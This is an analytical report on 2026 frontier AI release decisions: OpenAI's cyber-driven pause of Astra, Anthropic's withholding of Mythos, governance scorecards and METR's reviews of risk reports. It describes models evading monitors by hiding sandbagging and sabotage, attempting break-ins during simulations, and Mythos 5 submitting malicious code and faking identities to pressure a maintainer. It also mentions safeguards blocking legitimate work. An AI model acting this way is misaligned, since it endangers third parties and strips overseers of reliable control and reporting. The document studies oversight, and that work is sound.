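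Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had not taken part. But on the night of 6 August, the company concluded from new tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls.

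Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks. It also quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had volunteered its plans to the government.

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that a significant number of other tasks were waiting for secure environments. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The run, which was for future versions of Astra, restarted on 28 August.

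On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning.

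OpenAI first restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and set monitors to stop work that looked unauthorised. It also trained Astra to refuse more attempts to trick it into helping with attacks. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these attempts, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack and run without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

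OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that one safeguard had weakened because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers asked it to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage. OpenAI judged this acceptable partly because other tests showed that Astra was less likely to break safety rules. On 9 September, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI added a fuller explanation of those tests' limits. It cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and it clarified how the break-in simulation related to Astra's training. Outside readers of the original card would have had less reason for caution during the first six days.

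OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would keep some businesses and agencies from using Astra to strengthen their own defences. These needless holds are smaller than a delayed launch and easier to count, because users notice them and complain.

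### Who decided about Astra

Under OpenAI's written rules, its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release. In its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, the company wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither the group nor the committee. On 1 September it did use the test from those rules, that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Somebody had therefore probably applied the procedure, but OpenAI did not publish a recommendation, a vote or the decision-maker's name.

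The missing names matter because the delay could have happened in several quite different ways. The chief executive may have ordered it on his own initiative, in which case a hybrid role worked well. He may have accepted the advisory group's recommendation, which would show that an adviser without a veto can be effective when the person in charge listens. Or the committee may have refused its approval until the safeguards improved, in which case an independent veto caused the delay. OpenAI's announcements would have looked much the same in each case. Zico Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice asked for delays does not establish which of these happened.

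Astra was also an easier test of restraint than the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's models had attacked another company a few weeks earlier, and Astra's scores suggested the same kind of danger. The GPT-4o update had good scores, and only the testers' impressions were bad. OpenAI followed its measurements both times. Two decisions are too few to establish a habit, but the rule change of May 2025 gives an OpenAI engineer with an unquantified worry more reason for encouragement than the Astra delay does.

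Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve Astra's release. American officials examined the model beforehand, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that they had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this was less reassuring than it sounded. The executive order behind the review lets developers give agencies access for up to 30 days but expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI's own classification of Astra was therefore the binding one.

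David Robinson, who led the writing of Astra's safety report, later resigned. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that fixing this requires changing their culture as well as their rules. Someone in his job sees more of the evidence than almost anyone outside the company's leadership, but his complaint was general and does not establish that a manager overrode a particular judgement about Astra.

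Paul Christiano's seat on the committee may make its later decisions more informative. In public lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued, speaking only for himself, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they must. If the committee quickly approves OpenAI's next major model, either the model's safeguards will have satisfied him or his colleagues will have outvoted him. Outsiders could tell which if the committee published its votes, as NASA did with the two refusals before the shuttle flight STS-121.

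### A model that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic's hold on Claude Mythos is the longest documented at a frontier developer. The company announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could fix their software first. As thezvi noted in *Claude Mythos*, no developer had initially withheld a model from the public in this way since OpenAI's GPT-2, which proved harmless.

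thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. He thought the company had probably given up a large part of a commercial lead of several months. This is his own account, written to defend the company's reputation, but outsiders can confirm that the public had no access in April and May.

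Anthropic's written rules cannot fully explain this restraint. In February, the month it first had such models, the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its controls. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while careless ones continued. Anthropic then held Mythos back anyway. An executive who answers for both safety and revenue can evidently accept a large loss for safety, but he or a successor would be just as free to decide the other way next time.

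In June, Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, called Fable 5. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. The order was a real outside veto, but it came after the release and relied on a law written for another purpose. It is hard to tell whether the suspension prevented any harm. If the government was wrong, it needlessly suspended for a few weeks a model that Anthropic had already delayed for months.

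Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the more dangerous version, Mythos 5, was still available only to selected partners in October. A test in July had provided evidence that this restriction was sensible. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. Anthropic later replayed the episode many times from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

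Evidence that a hold was right, like this, is rare. NASA got such evidence when a thruster failed on the empty Starliner after it had kept its astronauts off. The evidence here supports the hold less clearly than in the Starliner case, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses for general release. It also shows that withholding a model from the public does not prevent harm from tests or internal use. The institute also saw models other than Mythos 5 make unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

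In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen sources and summarised by IBTimes UK (2026). Some employees feared that their leaders would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold a model back "even when it costs us", but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees had legal protection for some kinds of internal report, yet at least some chose to speak to journalists. They may have tried the internal routes first, or thought that reporting to the people in charge of the release would achieve little.

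### Scores for the written rules

Because so few decisions are on record, most outside reviewers assess what developers have promised. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), published by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores twelve companies' published policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores.

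Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. That gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risks do not exist yet. If so, most developers could improve their decision procedures without waiting for new research.

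Two of the criteria concern independent roles. Most companies scored zero on the criterion for an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero on the one for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the policies were unclear about who had the final decision or a veto.

Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its risk officer, and the next companies scored 25. But companies earned points for describing the post, whether or not its holder was independent, and Anthropic's officer held a hybrid role. The researchers say that they scored the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and that documents may not match practice. Practice can be either weaker or stronger than the documents suggest. Anthropic withheld its best model for months, which no one would have expected from its score of 34 per cent.

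The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies for its summer 2026 index. It collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grade and the grades for the two areas most relevant to release decisions.

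| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

A company could earn a B for governance even if its chief executive alone decided every release, because three of the grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Experts grade the rules on internal decisions under safety frameworks, where those rules are one of four indicators, and each expert chose how much weight to give that indicator.

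The institute's written comments are more useful here than its grades. It found that even the fuller policies sometimes left unclear who had the authority to decide. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It advised OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

That last change would give an adviser a veto, but members who depend on the same leaders for reappointment might use it sparingly. The recommendation would do more good if it also called for someone outside the product line, such as the foundation's board, to appoint the members.

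Both assessments ranked Anthropic first, but each ranking adds only limited support to the other because the reviewers relied on many of the same published documents. Neither group of reviewers could observe a decision being made. The institute stopped collecting evidence two months before OpenAI slowed Astra, so its grades do not reflect that delay.

### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

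METR has seen more than the other reviewers. Anthropic periodically publishes a report on how large it believes the risks from its models are, and in 2026 it let METR read less redacted versions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July, including an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that the company used internally. The report also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, so the review is not an independent check.

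In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

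The reviewers revised one of their judgements after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, concluding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that an organisation selects can criticise freely and still miss the problem, as NASA's outside advisory panel did before *Challenger*.

Even this review was limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and could not examine the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small wording changes after the company's comments without altering its conclusions. The arrangement gave the reviewers no veto over the models.

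The terms were better for the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic supplied the private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material was important to the findings. This resembles a rule that lets a manager overrule an engineer but requires the manager to record having done so.

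With that access, METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low in July. But it disagreed with Anthropic about a matter closer to a release decision, the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. The company writes its thresholds, revises them and judges whether a model has reached them, three jobs that NASA and the US Navy divide between offices. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to continue.

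METR also published its reviews late, about 14 and 16 weeks after the date to which the risk report applied. A reviewer with a veto would have had to finish before the release or delay it, and a study this thorough might add months to every launch. Without a veto, METR can be thorough but can influence only what the company does next. METR (2026) issued a second version of its review of the previous risk report, from February, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside criticism can therefore lead a developer to correct its account of a model's risks, though by then people may have been using the model for months.
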